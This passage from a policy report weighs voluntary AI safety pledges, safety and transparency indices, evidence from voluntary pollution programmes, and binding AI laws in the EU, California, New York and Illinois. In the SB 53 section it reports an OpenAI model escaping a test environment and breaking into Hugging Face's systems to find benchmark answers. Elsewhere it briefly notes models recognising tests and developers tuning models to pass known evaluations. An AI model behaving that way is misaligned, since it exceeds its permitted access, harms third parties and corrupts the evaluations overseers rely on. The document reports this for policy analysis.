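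The deadline apparently had little effect on companies that missed it. In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed the same ten companies as having published frameworks, plus Magic and Nvidia, two of the four later signatories. Eight of the twenty signatories still had no published framework, including all three from China. The later signatories had less time to prepare, since the British government added them to its page on the pledge, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), only three days before the Paris summit, but by December they had had ten months.

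Counting published documents is a lenient way to judge compliance. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, checked whether companies had met every component of the Seoul pledge and concluded that most of the sixteen had not, including Meta, xAI and Mistral. Meta had published a framework on time, so it would count as compliant if that were the only test.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at quality, scoring twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria that drew on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers work for SaferAI, a group that promotes stronger AI risk management. The criteria covered how companies identify, measure and reduce risks and decide who is responsible. The scores were low, which the researchers accepted might be natural in such a young field. They also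 found many commitments so vague that an outsider could not predict what a company would do or determine afterwards whether it had kept its word, which is harder to excuse.

Companies can also change their frameworks. In July 2026 reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). An auditor who compares a company's conduct only with its current framework would miss such changes, and would find a company compliant if it replaced a demanding promise with an easier one and kept that.

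### The transparency and safety indices

Two regular scorecards cover more than any single pledge. One, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their main models, including the data and computing power they used, the risks they found, and the effects on users. Its latest edition appears to be *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (December 2025), in which the average score fell to 40 from 58 in 2024.

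Part of that fall comes from changes in the index. The 2025 edition was the first to revise the original indicators, and it added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The added companies can't easily explain the drop in Meta's own score from 60 to 31, though the new indicators may account for some of it. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* described Meta's drop as a real decrease in transparency.

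The thirteen companies in the 2025 index fell into three groups, with average scores of about 75, 35 and 15, according to Stanford University (2025). Stanford HAI attributed the differences mainly to how much each company chose to prioritise transparency, rather than to industry-wide incentives. If customers or investors strongly punished secrecy, the lowest scorers would probably catch up.

IBM had the highest score but scored zero for red-teaming in Wang and colleagues' study and was missing from METR's list of published frameworks. A company can document its models very well and still disclose little about how it tests them for severe risks. IBM also builds less capable models than the leading developers, so it may have less to test.

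The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index measures safety more directly. A panel of outside experts grades each company using public information and companies' answers to a survey. Five companies took part in the survey for the first time in the winter 2025 edition (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*).

For the latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, a panel graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta got a D+. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Alibaba each got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Meta's grade had risen since the winter edition, while the grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek had fallen. For risk assessment, the part closest to testing, the top three companies each got a C+.

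The top grade has changed little since the first edition in December 2024. That edition covered six companies, and Anthropic led with a C, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. Small changes in grade could come from a different panel or different questions. A low grade also doesn't prove that a company's products are dangerous. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the grades combine technical risk assessment with matters such as governance and transparency, and don't certify how safely a particular model performs.

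An index can change what companies disclose. For the 2024 transparency index, developers submitted reports that included previously unpublished information on an average of about 17 indicators each. The companies had no legal duty to respond, so these disclosures are an unusually direct sign of reputational pressure. The lower scores a year later suggest that the effect may not last.

### Disclosing a test, running it, and running it because of a pledge

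A system card stating that outside experts tested a model before release shows only that the developer disclosed a test, not that the test happened as described or that a pledge led the developer to run it.

Wang and colleagues measured what companies disclosed, although people often cite their results as a measure of compliance. The 53% figure could understate compliance, because companies keep some good practices private, or overstate it, because a company may not do everything it describes. The transparency index has the same limitation, and the Future of Life Institute's survey depends on companies answering honestly.

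*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes a way to check companies' conduct. Translating each commitment into specific controls first, as financial auditors do, is more practical than grading it as written, which would leave the result open to interpretation. For the promise about model weights, one control might be that a manager approves every account with access and reviews the list each month. The reviewer could then compare a sample of accounts with staff records. This would settle whether Cohere restricts access to its weights, which can't be determined from its web page.

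Even a perfect compliance review would not show that the pledge caused a company's conduct. To show that, an auditor would need to estimate what the company would have done without the pledge. Wang and colleagues did not try to estimate this. Their search also covered company activities from the start of 2023, several months before the first companies signed, so practices that predated the pledge could earn points.

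Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI earned the point for external red-teaming by taking part in the Red Teaming Challenge at a hacker conference in August 2023. They did not sign the White House commitments until September, so the pledge is very unlikely to have caused them to take part, though they may already have been discussing it with officials. These four companies account for half the points on that indicator.

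### Why early signers and Forum members score higher

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69% in Wang and colleagues' study, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Signing early or joining the Forum did not necessarily make companies more responsible.

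Selection more likely explains much of the gap. The White House first approached leading developers, which already had safety teams, policy staff and a lot of public documentation. The Forum was open to companies that built frontier models and showed a commitment to safety. Companies with good practices were therefore more likely to enter both groups. Wang and colleagues also suspected that the first group's business practices better matched the commitments.

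The July 2023 signers were the six Forum members and Inflection, so the two groups are almost the same. Inflection scored 37%, below the average for the September group, so signing early did not guarantee a high score. However, Inflection is an unusual case because Microsoft hired most of its staff in March 2024.

Forum membership also raised scores directly, because Wang and colleagues accepted it as evidence for two of the 30 indicators, one on sharing information with other companies and one on belonging to a forum that shares information about risks. Without those two indicators, the gap between members and other companies would narrow from about 34 percentage points to 30. The Forum may also have had some influence, since it published technical reports on how to put safety frameworks into practice, but scores from a single date can't separate that influence from selection.

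### Comparing signers with others, and with their own past

A better audit would score companies before and after a pledge and include some that never signed. Suppose signers' scores for outside testing rose from 50 to 70, while non-signers' rose from 20 to 35. An auditor who compared only the final scores would credit the pledge with 35 points, and one who looked only at the signers' improvement would credit it with 20. But the non-signers improved by 15 points without a pledge, so the best estimate of its effect is 5 points, assuming the signers would also have improved by 15 without it.

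That last condition is hard to meet because nearly all the leading American developers signed the White House commitments, so the available non-signers tend to be smaller, younger or foreign. Non-signers may also copy the signers, which would make a successful pledge look useless. Researchers who study other industries have had more companies and longer records to work with.

The Safety Index allows a rough comparison between companies that signed the Seoul commitments and companies that didn't. Z.ai, which signed, and Alibaba, which didn't, both got a D- for the quality of their safety frameworks. Mistral, which signed, and DeepSeek, which didn't, both got an F. The best grades went to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but all three had published frameworks before the Seoul summit. These few cases provide no evidence that signing alone produced a good framework.

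The publication dates are more favourable to the pledge. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published their frameworks in the first half of February 2025, just as the deadline arrived. The companies might have published something eventually without the pledge, and xAI's draft suggests that the company was mainly trying to meet the deadline, but the pledge very probably influenced when they published.

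This is the best evidence in these audits that a voluntary commitment changed what AI companies did. The commitment also specified a date and a product that anyone could look for. Most provisions of the White House commitments specified neither. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies report publicly six months after making a pledge, partly to show whether they had done anything they wouldn't have done anyway.

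### No audit yet of the Joint Commitment

No audit of the September 2026 Joint Commitment seems to have appeared by early December. An audit would have had little to examine, because the signatories have until the end of the year to hire their auditors. They also agreed to announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by then, but Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

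Outsiders will soon be able to check whether each company has named an auditor, but they may find it much harder to learn what the auditor does. The accord doesn't set detailed technical standards for what an auditor must test, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, added that it doesn't say who may serve as an auditor, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these gaps.

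A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls and ask it to examine only a few of them. A favourable report would provide little information about risks outside its scope. Future auditors of the pledge should look for the contract's terms and the findings, since a press release naming a well-known firm would show only that the company had hired it.

Audits also need a baseline. Several signatories already had internal safety teams and used outside evaluators before September 2026, so finding either in January will not show that the accord worked. A record of what each company was doing in August would be far more useful, and someone would have to compile it soon.

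### The case for pledges

Defenders of pledges can accept most of these criticisms. Even Wang and colleagues noted that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches, pursue goals other than minimizing legal risk, and follow similar practices in countries with different laws. The companies' commitments to the Biden White House also outlasted that administration, even though Donald Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI.

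A stronger argument for pledges is that they create shared expectations. No leading developer had published a safety framework before September 2023, but twelve companies had by the end of 2025. Stelling and colleagues found that lawmakers were increasingly building these documents into reporting requirements. Even a weak framework may matter later, because legislators can more easily require companies to improve an existing document than to write a new one. The danger is that the companies' vague wording will become the legal standard.

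Pledges probably also helped the government testing bodies. The British and American institutes could not demand access to models, so they needed companies that had publicly accepted outside testing. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US institute about a year after promising the White House that they would allow such tests and share information. But the governments also gave the institutes staff and money, and the companies had their own reasons to cooperate, so the pledges may have made the first agreements easier to reach without being necessary.

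The clearest benefit of the pledges is that critics can cite them. The British parliamentarians who complained about Google's late system card could point to a promise Google had made in Seoul. The Midas Project could name the companies that fell short, and Wang and colleagues needed a written pledge to score against. Wang and colleagues also cited a 2024 study by Kogen of a similar index for technology and telecoms companies. From internal documents and interviews with companies and civil society groups, Kogen concluded that the index gave campaigners clear, newsworthy information they could use.

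Wang and colleagues warned that a public commitment can make a company appear to be acting when it has changed nothing. If that appearance persuades legislators to wait, a pledge could leave the public worse off than no pledge. Defenders of such pledges would reply that no strict law was about to pass in the United States in 2023, so companies had little regulation to fend off.

Some supporters of pledges did not consider them sufficient. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments in 2024 but said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them, Tech Monitor reported. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that outside testers can find flaws before release but also need measurement standards, ways to report failed checks, and a duty on companies to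 fix what the testers find. The Joint Commitment leaves room for such a duty with the statement that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

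## What studies of voluntary programmes in other industries found

Economists who study pollution have earlier records and data on non-members, both of which audits of AI pledges lack. Since 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has collected yearly reports of toxic releases from factories above a certain size, whether or not they belong to a voluntary programme. Researchers could use these reports to compare members with non-members for a decade or more. They disagree about some programmes, but joining alone seems to have changed little. Programmes did better when outsiders checked the members and a regulator could act against them.

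### Companies that join differ from companies that don't

A company's reasons for joining may also affect how much it pollutes. One that has already ordered cleaner equipment might join to get credit for it, making the programme look effective even if it changed nothing. Another might join to deflect criticism of a bad record, and if its pollution is also hard to reduce, the programme would look less effective than it is. This problem is called selection bias, and researchers can't know beforehand in which direction it will skew their results.

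Comparing companies of the same size and sector removes some bias, but not the bias caused by unrecorded differences, such as how much a plant manager cares about pollution. Much of the disagreement below is about how to deal with these differences.

### Responsible Care

The US chemical industry's trade association created the Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. Every member of the association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste but did not specify by how much. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company assessed itself once a year, and the association never expelled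 one for falling short.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox published the first large test of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, covering 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and sector. Members were larger and better known than other chemical companies, and dirtier than others in the same sectors.

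From 1990 to 1996, members improved more slowly than comparable non-members. King and Lenox then used a fixed-effects model, which compares each company with itself over time to remove lasting differences between companies. This model also estimated slower improvement among members, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Such an estimate relies only on companies that joined or left during those years, and few did.

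Compared with the years before the programme, the yearly rate of improvement after 1990 also rose more among non-members (by about 11 percentage points) than among members (by about 2). One interpretation King and Lenox offered is that the programme drew public attention to companies outside it, which then cleaned up faster. If so, Responsible Care reduced pollution, but comparing members with non-members makes it look like a failure.

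The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction since joining even if the programme did not contribute to it.

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. To deal with selection, it used instrumental variables, which are factors that make a company more likely to join the voluntary programme but don't otherwise affect the pollution being measured. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If regulators or neighbours press Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow has more reason to join, and its Louisiana plant then becomes a member too. But the New Jersey pressure gives Dow no direct reason to change anything in Louisiana.

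Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of plants whose sister plants are under pressure belong to member companies, compared with 20% of other plants, and that the first group pollutes 4% more. If pressure on sister plants affects a plant's pollution only by leading its company to join, then the 40-percentage-point difference in membership caused the 4% difference in pollution. Membership would therefore raise a plant's pollution by about 10%.

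Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution at all plants in the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of average reductions. The method assumes that what a company learns at one plant doesn't help it clean up another, which is questionable because Responsible Care encouraged members to share such lessons. An earlier draft of the paper, which covered fewer plants, found no clear average effect in either direction. The evidence that members failed to reduce their pollution more than non-members is therefore stronger than the evidence that membership increased it.

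The programme did better on accidents than on pollution. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied 2,963 chemical plants and found that membership improved safety. This may be because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own staff, so managers have good reason to follow safety advice from other members. Routine pollution mostly harms people outside the plant. If that explanation is right, an AI developer would act more quickly on a tester's warning about theft of its model than on a warning about harm to people outside the company.

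### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 the EPA asked companies to help cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. About 1,300 companies joined. They did not have to accept individual numerical targets and faced no penalty for dropping out. The EPA offered publicity, certificates and information about cleaner technology.

The US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme, a voluntary scheme to reduce toxic pollution, officially offered participants no legal advantage. Innes and Sam (2008) quoted the agency's statement that participation was "enforcement neutral". But they also found that participants experienced fewer inspections and enforcement actions, according to a review by Coglianese and Nash (2016), *Motivating Without Mandates*. Companies may therefore have had a legal incentive to join.

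By the EPA's count, releases had halved by 1994, a year early. The first major evaluation, Khanna and Damon's *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program* (1999), was also favourable. It studied chemical companies and corrected for selection by estimating how likely each company was to join, then using that estimate to calculate the programme's effect. It found a significant decline in releases from 1991 to 1993, which Coglianese and Nash put at about 28%. Participation also reduced companies' current return on investment but raised their expected long-run profitability.

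Later researchers pointed out that much of the national decline had other causes. Because the EPA measured from 1988, companies could claim credit for reductions they had made before the programme began. Two of the 17 chemicals damaged the ozone layer, and an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol, already required companies to phase them out. Those two made up about 14% of releases in 1988, and their releases fell by 86% while releases of the others fell by 40%, according to Bi and Khanna (2008), *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases*. By those figures, the two chemicals account for roughly a quarter of the total reduction. The EPA had also announced plans to regulate most of the 17 under the Clean Air Act.

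Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises*, examined companies in 19 industry groups and attributed the decline to an independent trend. (This is Neha Khanna. Madhu Khanna co-wrote the 1999 evaluation and the papers with Bi.)

The dispute then turned to whether participation should be measured by company or by plant. The EPA counted a company as a participant even if only one of its plants took part. In the data for *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Bi and Khanna, 2012), participating companies owned 5,832 plants, of which only 1,033 had joined. When Bi and Khanna counted only those plants as participants, they found that these plants reduced their releases significantly faster than others. The effect was weaker when they measured participation by company, as most earlier researchers had.

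But Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, found no effect when they compared 126 participating plants with 1,908 other plants owned by participating companies. This comparison controls for the company's decision to join. It could also hide a real effect, because a company that made a pledge might have cut releases at plants that never signed up individually. Bi and Khanna's comparison group included plants whose owners had not joined.

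The raw reductions that Vidovic and Khanna reported for 1991 to 1995, before correcting for selection, show how much the findings depend on the choice of comparison.

| Group | Participants' reduction | Non-participants' reduction |
|---|---|---|
| All companies in the EPA's data | 41.8% | 30.4% |
| Publicly traded companies in the study | 42.4% | 43.6% |
| All plants of participating companies in the EPA's data | 52.3% | 39.5% |
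| Plants of participating companies in the study | 46.3% | 42.8% |

A campaigner for voluntary programmes could cite the first row and an opponent the second, and both would be quoting correct figures.

In 2008 Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides pooled the results of earlier studies of voluntary environmental programmes. They found that participants on average improved no more than non-participants. Their average combines strict and lenient programmes, and it can't remove selection bias that the original researchers failed to correct. Coglianese and Nash's review was slightly more favourable, finding that some programmes had real but small effects. The effect of the EPA's Climate Wise programme, for example, lasted two years at most.

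### Programmes with outside checks

ISO 14001 is an international standard for how a company manages its effect on the environment. To be certified, a facility must have an outside auditor confirm that its management system meets the standard. *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets*, an evaluation of thousands of US manufacturing facilities, found that the standard attracted companies that already performed better than average, and that these companies improved further after adopting it. Responsible Care, which had no outside checks at the time, had attracted the more polluting companies.

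The improvement was modest. In one study that Coglianese and Nash reviewed, certified facilities were out of compliance with the law for only about a week less than other facilities. That may be because auditors check whether a company has a system for managing pollution, not how much it pollutes. The audits that AI companies must commission under the Joint Commitment could have a similar weakness if auditors examine internal controls without testing the models.

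Government involvement doesn't guarantee that a voluntary programme will check its members well. The EPA's Performance Track programme publicly recognised facilities as environmental leaders and promised them fewer routine inspections. In 2007 the agency's inspector general found that some members had more violations and toxic releases than their sector's average, and that many had not met their commitments.

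Stricter entry rules can keep out poor performers, but they also reduce membership. Performance Track had about 575 members at its peak, out of hundreds of thousands of facilities that might have joined. Coglianese and Nash described a "participation paradox", in which the programmes with the greatest benefits attract the fewest members because governments make them harder to enter. The US review of AI models, by contrast, has loose terms, so high participation would be weak evidence of its effect.

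Responsible Care eventually became stricter. When Lenox presented the findings again in 2002, the industry replied that it had replaced the old codes and added a security programme with third-party verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 every member needed outside certification, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. King wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that a federal report had credited the research with a direct role in improving the programme. The research was possible only because the law required both members and non-members to publish their emissions.

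### Grades in restaurant windows

In 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants hygiene grades to display in their windows. Inspectors already visited restaurants, but customers rarely saw the results, and the county couldn't punish a restaurant that scored above 60 out of 100. At that time, only a quarter of restaurants were clean enough for an A, according to a summary of the research in the magazine Choices.

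Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), found that after restaurant hygiene cards appeared, inspection scores rose and customers began to respond to differences in hygiene. They estimated that hospitalisations for foodborne illness fell by 20%, and found that this was not just because customers had moved to cleaner restaurants. The estimate became one of the best-known results in research on disclosure.

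The finding that restaurant hygiene grade cards reduced illness in Los Angeles has not held up. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) repeated the comparison between Los Angeles and the rest of California with more hospital records and new data on illnesses that doctors must report. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California before the cards appeared, so illness would have fallen afterwards in any case. The original comparison counted that fall as an effect of the cards. The paper also found the same apparent benefit in nearby counties that had not changed their grading.

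Their criticism concerns illness, so restaurants may still have become cleaner in the ways inspectors measure, but better scores don't necessarily mean less harm. Leslie himself cautioned, in an article by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005), that health insurers under a similar scheme might work towards the best grade even if the criteria were poor. An AI developer could likewise train a model to refuse the requests that testers are known to use without making it much safer against other requests.

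Jin and Leslie (2009), in *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene*, found that even without grade cards, belonging to a chain gave a restaurant a reason to keep clean, although franchised branches tended to free-ride on the chain's reputation. Hygiene also depended on how many customers were likely to return. Grade cards still led to significantly better hygiene, so reputation alone had left much room for improvement.

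The evidence from restaurant inspections supports publishing the results of compulsory tests. It isn't evidence for voluntary testing, because a restaurant can't refuse an inspection. In a similar case from the history of the 33/50 programme, companies that featured prominently in an advertisement naming large polluters immediately approached the EPA with pledges, according to Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation*.

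### When a regulator stands behind the promise

The most direct evidence on promises and enforcement comes from a 2010 study by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel. They examined US industrial facilities that had promised the EPA they would look for their own violations and report them. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to do so if they had made the promise under an explicit threat of sanctions or had poor compliance records.

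A specific threat may work differently from frequent inspection because a company may be able to satisfy the official who made the threat just by signing a promise. Inspections continue after the company has signed. This evidence suggests that if a government pushes AI developers into a public commitment and then stops checking, it should expect little from those that were most reluctant to sign.

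The US nuclear industry is the best-known success. After the Three Mile Island accident, reactor operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which assesses its own members. Twice it passed an assessment to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which then inspected the plant and in one case ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees credited the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents and called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox thought the threat of the commission stepping in helped explain why the nuclear programme did better than Responsible Care. They also noted that the nuclear programme had fewer members and that regulation had limited competition between members.

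This is a single case with no comparison group, since the same regulator oversaw every US operator, but other evidence is broadly consistent with it. Companies made larger cuts under 33/50 in states where environmental groups had many members, perhaps because stricter regulation was more likely there. Chile negotiated agreements with several industries that included clear targets, deadlines, monitoring and penalties, and researchers attributed the agreements' success partly to the country's relatively strong regulator. Mexican officials chose a voluntary approach to pollution from tanneries because they couldn't enforce compulsory rules, and Coglianese and Nash explained that the same weakness undermined the voluntary programme.

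A threat of regulation also makes programmes harder to evaluate. If companies expect a law that would bind everyone, non-members have as much reason to clean up as members. A study that compares the two groups would then find no effect, even if the threat had reduced pollution everywhere.

### Which conditions AI testing meets

US pre-release testing provides fairly good outside verification because government testers examine the model itself, which is closer to measuring a factory's emissions than to reading its management plan. How much they learn depends on which version they can test and for how long.

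The results of the US review of AI models are classified, so outsiders have much less to judge companies by than they had in the chemical and restaurant industries. Critics of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, could look up every large plant's emissions, and diners could read a restaurant's hygiene grade on a card in its window.

Expulsion would probably be a poor penalty for AI developers. A trade association with 160 members can lose one without much damage, but only a handful of companies build frontier models. Officials most want to examine the models of a company that behaves badly, and expelling it would end their access. No public document sets out a procedure for removing a company from the US review or the Joint Commitment. Referral to a regulator, as in the nuclear industry, would suit this small group better, but CAISI has no regulator with clear powers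 over frontier models to refer a company to.

The export controls on Anthropic showed that the government can hurt a developer by other means. But the controls were a single, sudden order, while Short and Toffel's result was about steady surveillance by inspectors enforcing known rules.

### Few companies, new models and rare disasters

King and Lenox had about 1,500 companies to compare, whereas a study of frontier AI would have fewer than ten, and even the most careful correction for selection can't make up for so small a sample. Other concentrated industries also have a shortage of non-signers. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger noted in their earlier draft that almost every company in such industries tends to join a programme at the same time.

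The small number of AI developers may help a voluntary testing programme, because each has more at stake in the industry's reputation than one chemical company among hundreds.

AI technology changes much faster than a chemical plant does. Researchers could track the same 246 chemicals for ten years, but an AI developer may replace its best model several times in a single year. If a new model gives fewer dangerous answers than the last, the cause could be a tester's advice, a new training method, or a test that the new model has learned to recognise.

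The worst harms are also too rare for counting them to show whether a programme works. King and Lenox measured emissions instead of accidents partly because accidents reveal little about any one company's performance. Suppose each of five developers has a 2% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and a testing programme cuts that to 1%. The chance of ten years without a disaster would rise from about 36% to 61%. Halving the risk would be a major achievement, but a decade without a disaster would be unsurprising whether or not the programme worked.

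Researchers could measure more frequent events, such as how many serious flaws testers find and how quickly developers fix them. A rise in reported flaws could mean worse models or better testers, so these numbers would need careful interpretation. Developers would also have to report them in the same way whether or not they had joined a testing programme. The chemical studies had comparable data because reporting was compulsory, and King and Lenox warned that an investigation like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries.

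## What binding AI rules require and what they have changed

Frontier AI developers now have some compulsory reporting duties. By December 2026, the European Union and California had binding rules in force, and New York and Illinois had passed laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. All four require developers to document how they manage severe risks, but none requires them to give every new model to a government tester before release.

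| Rule | Who has the main duties | Outside testing | Deadline for reporting incidents | Largest fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable | Only if the Commission decides to evaluate a model | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |
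| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | None, but large developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators | 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | Yearly audit of compliance | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027, audits January 2028 |

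China comes closer to compulsory testing. Its internet regulator requires a security assessment of many chatbots before companies offer them to the public, though the tests mainly concern forbidden political content.

### The EU's AI Act and code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models must also test them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold.

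The code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply. A company that signs its safety chapter agrees to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each of its most advanced models by about the time it puts the model on the EU market. It also agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or the company cannot find suitable evaluators. The evaluators can be private firms.

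Companies that refuse to sign the voluntary code, as Meta did, still have to obey the Act. However, the Commission must consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine, which gives companies a legal incentive to sign. The US testing scheme has no such legal incentive.

The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order corrections. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that it can evaluate models before release. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes an evaluation as a possible next step if a company's documents are insufficient. A developer may therefore have to give officials access to a model, but only if officials request it. In September 2026 the Commission was still building secure environments for these evaluations and discussing them with Anthropic and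 OpenAI, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

### California's SB 53

In September 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it every year. When they release a frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and of the extent to which outside evaluators took part, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). About every three months, they must send the state's emergency office a confidential summary of the risks from using their models internally.

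The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" assessment by third parties. A company that used no outside testers could apparently comply by saying so. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill set no particular standards and required developers only to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

Smaller developers of frontier models, such as a company with $400 million in revenue, must also publish a basic report and notify the state about incidents, but the law's civil penalty applies only to large developers.

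The definition of an incident is narrow too. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Other harm counts if it comes from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The last category is a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases such a risk, outside a test designed to provoke deception.

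An OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face shows how much this leaves out. The model escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to a benchmark, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). No injuries were reported and there is no sign of damage near $1 billion, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack only if the model's behaviour met the test for deception.

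Legislators narrowed these categories before passing the bill. According to a bill analysis by the California Legislature, they also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and made the assessments of internal use confidential. Newsom had vetoed a much stricter California bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, SB 1047 would have required yearly audits and allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

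### New York and Illinois

New York weakened its RAISE Act between its passage and its start date. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amendments cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their original size, so a company now risks $1 million the first time it breaks the law and $3 million after that (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The final law also omits the outside audits included in earlier drafts (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*).

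New York's law is still somewhat stricter than California's. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. The framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each risk, which leaves less room for a vague answer than California's "approaches". A new office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules on reporting and publication, according to the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

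Large developers must also file a statement with that office before they develop or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement covers only the company's owners, addresses and contacts, so the requirement is closer to registration than to licensing. Companies that fail to file face penalties of up to $1,000 a day.

Illinois requires the audit that New York dropped. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this requirement a first, with no equivalent in the other two states. Most of the law's new burden comes from the duties to have a framework and an audit, which begin only in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

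A late version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and bars fees that depend on the audit's result. The auditor sees the unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted report within 30 days. These terms fill several of the gaps that Desai found in the Joint Commitment. But the auditor checks only whether the company followed the law and its own framework, and does not have to test a model.

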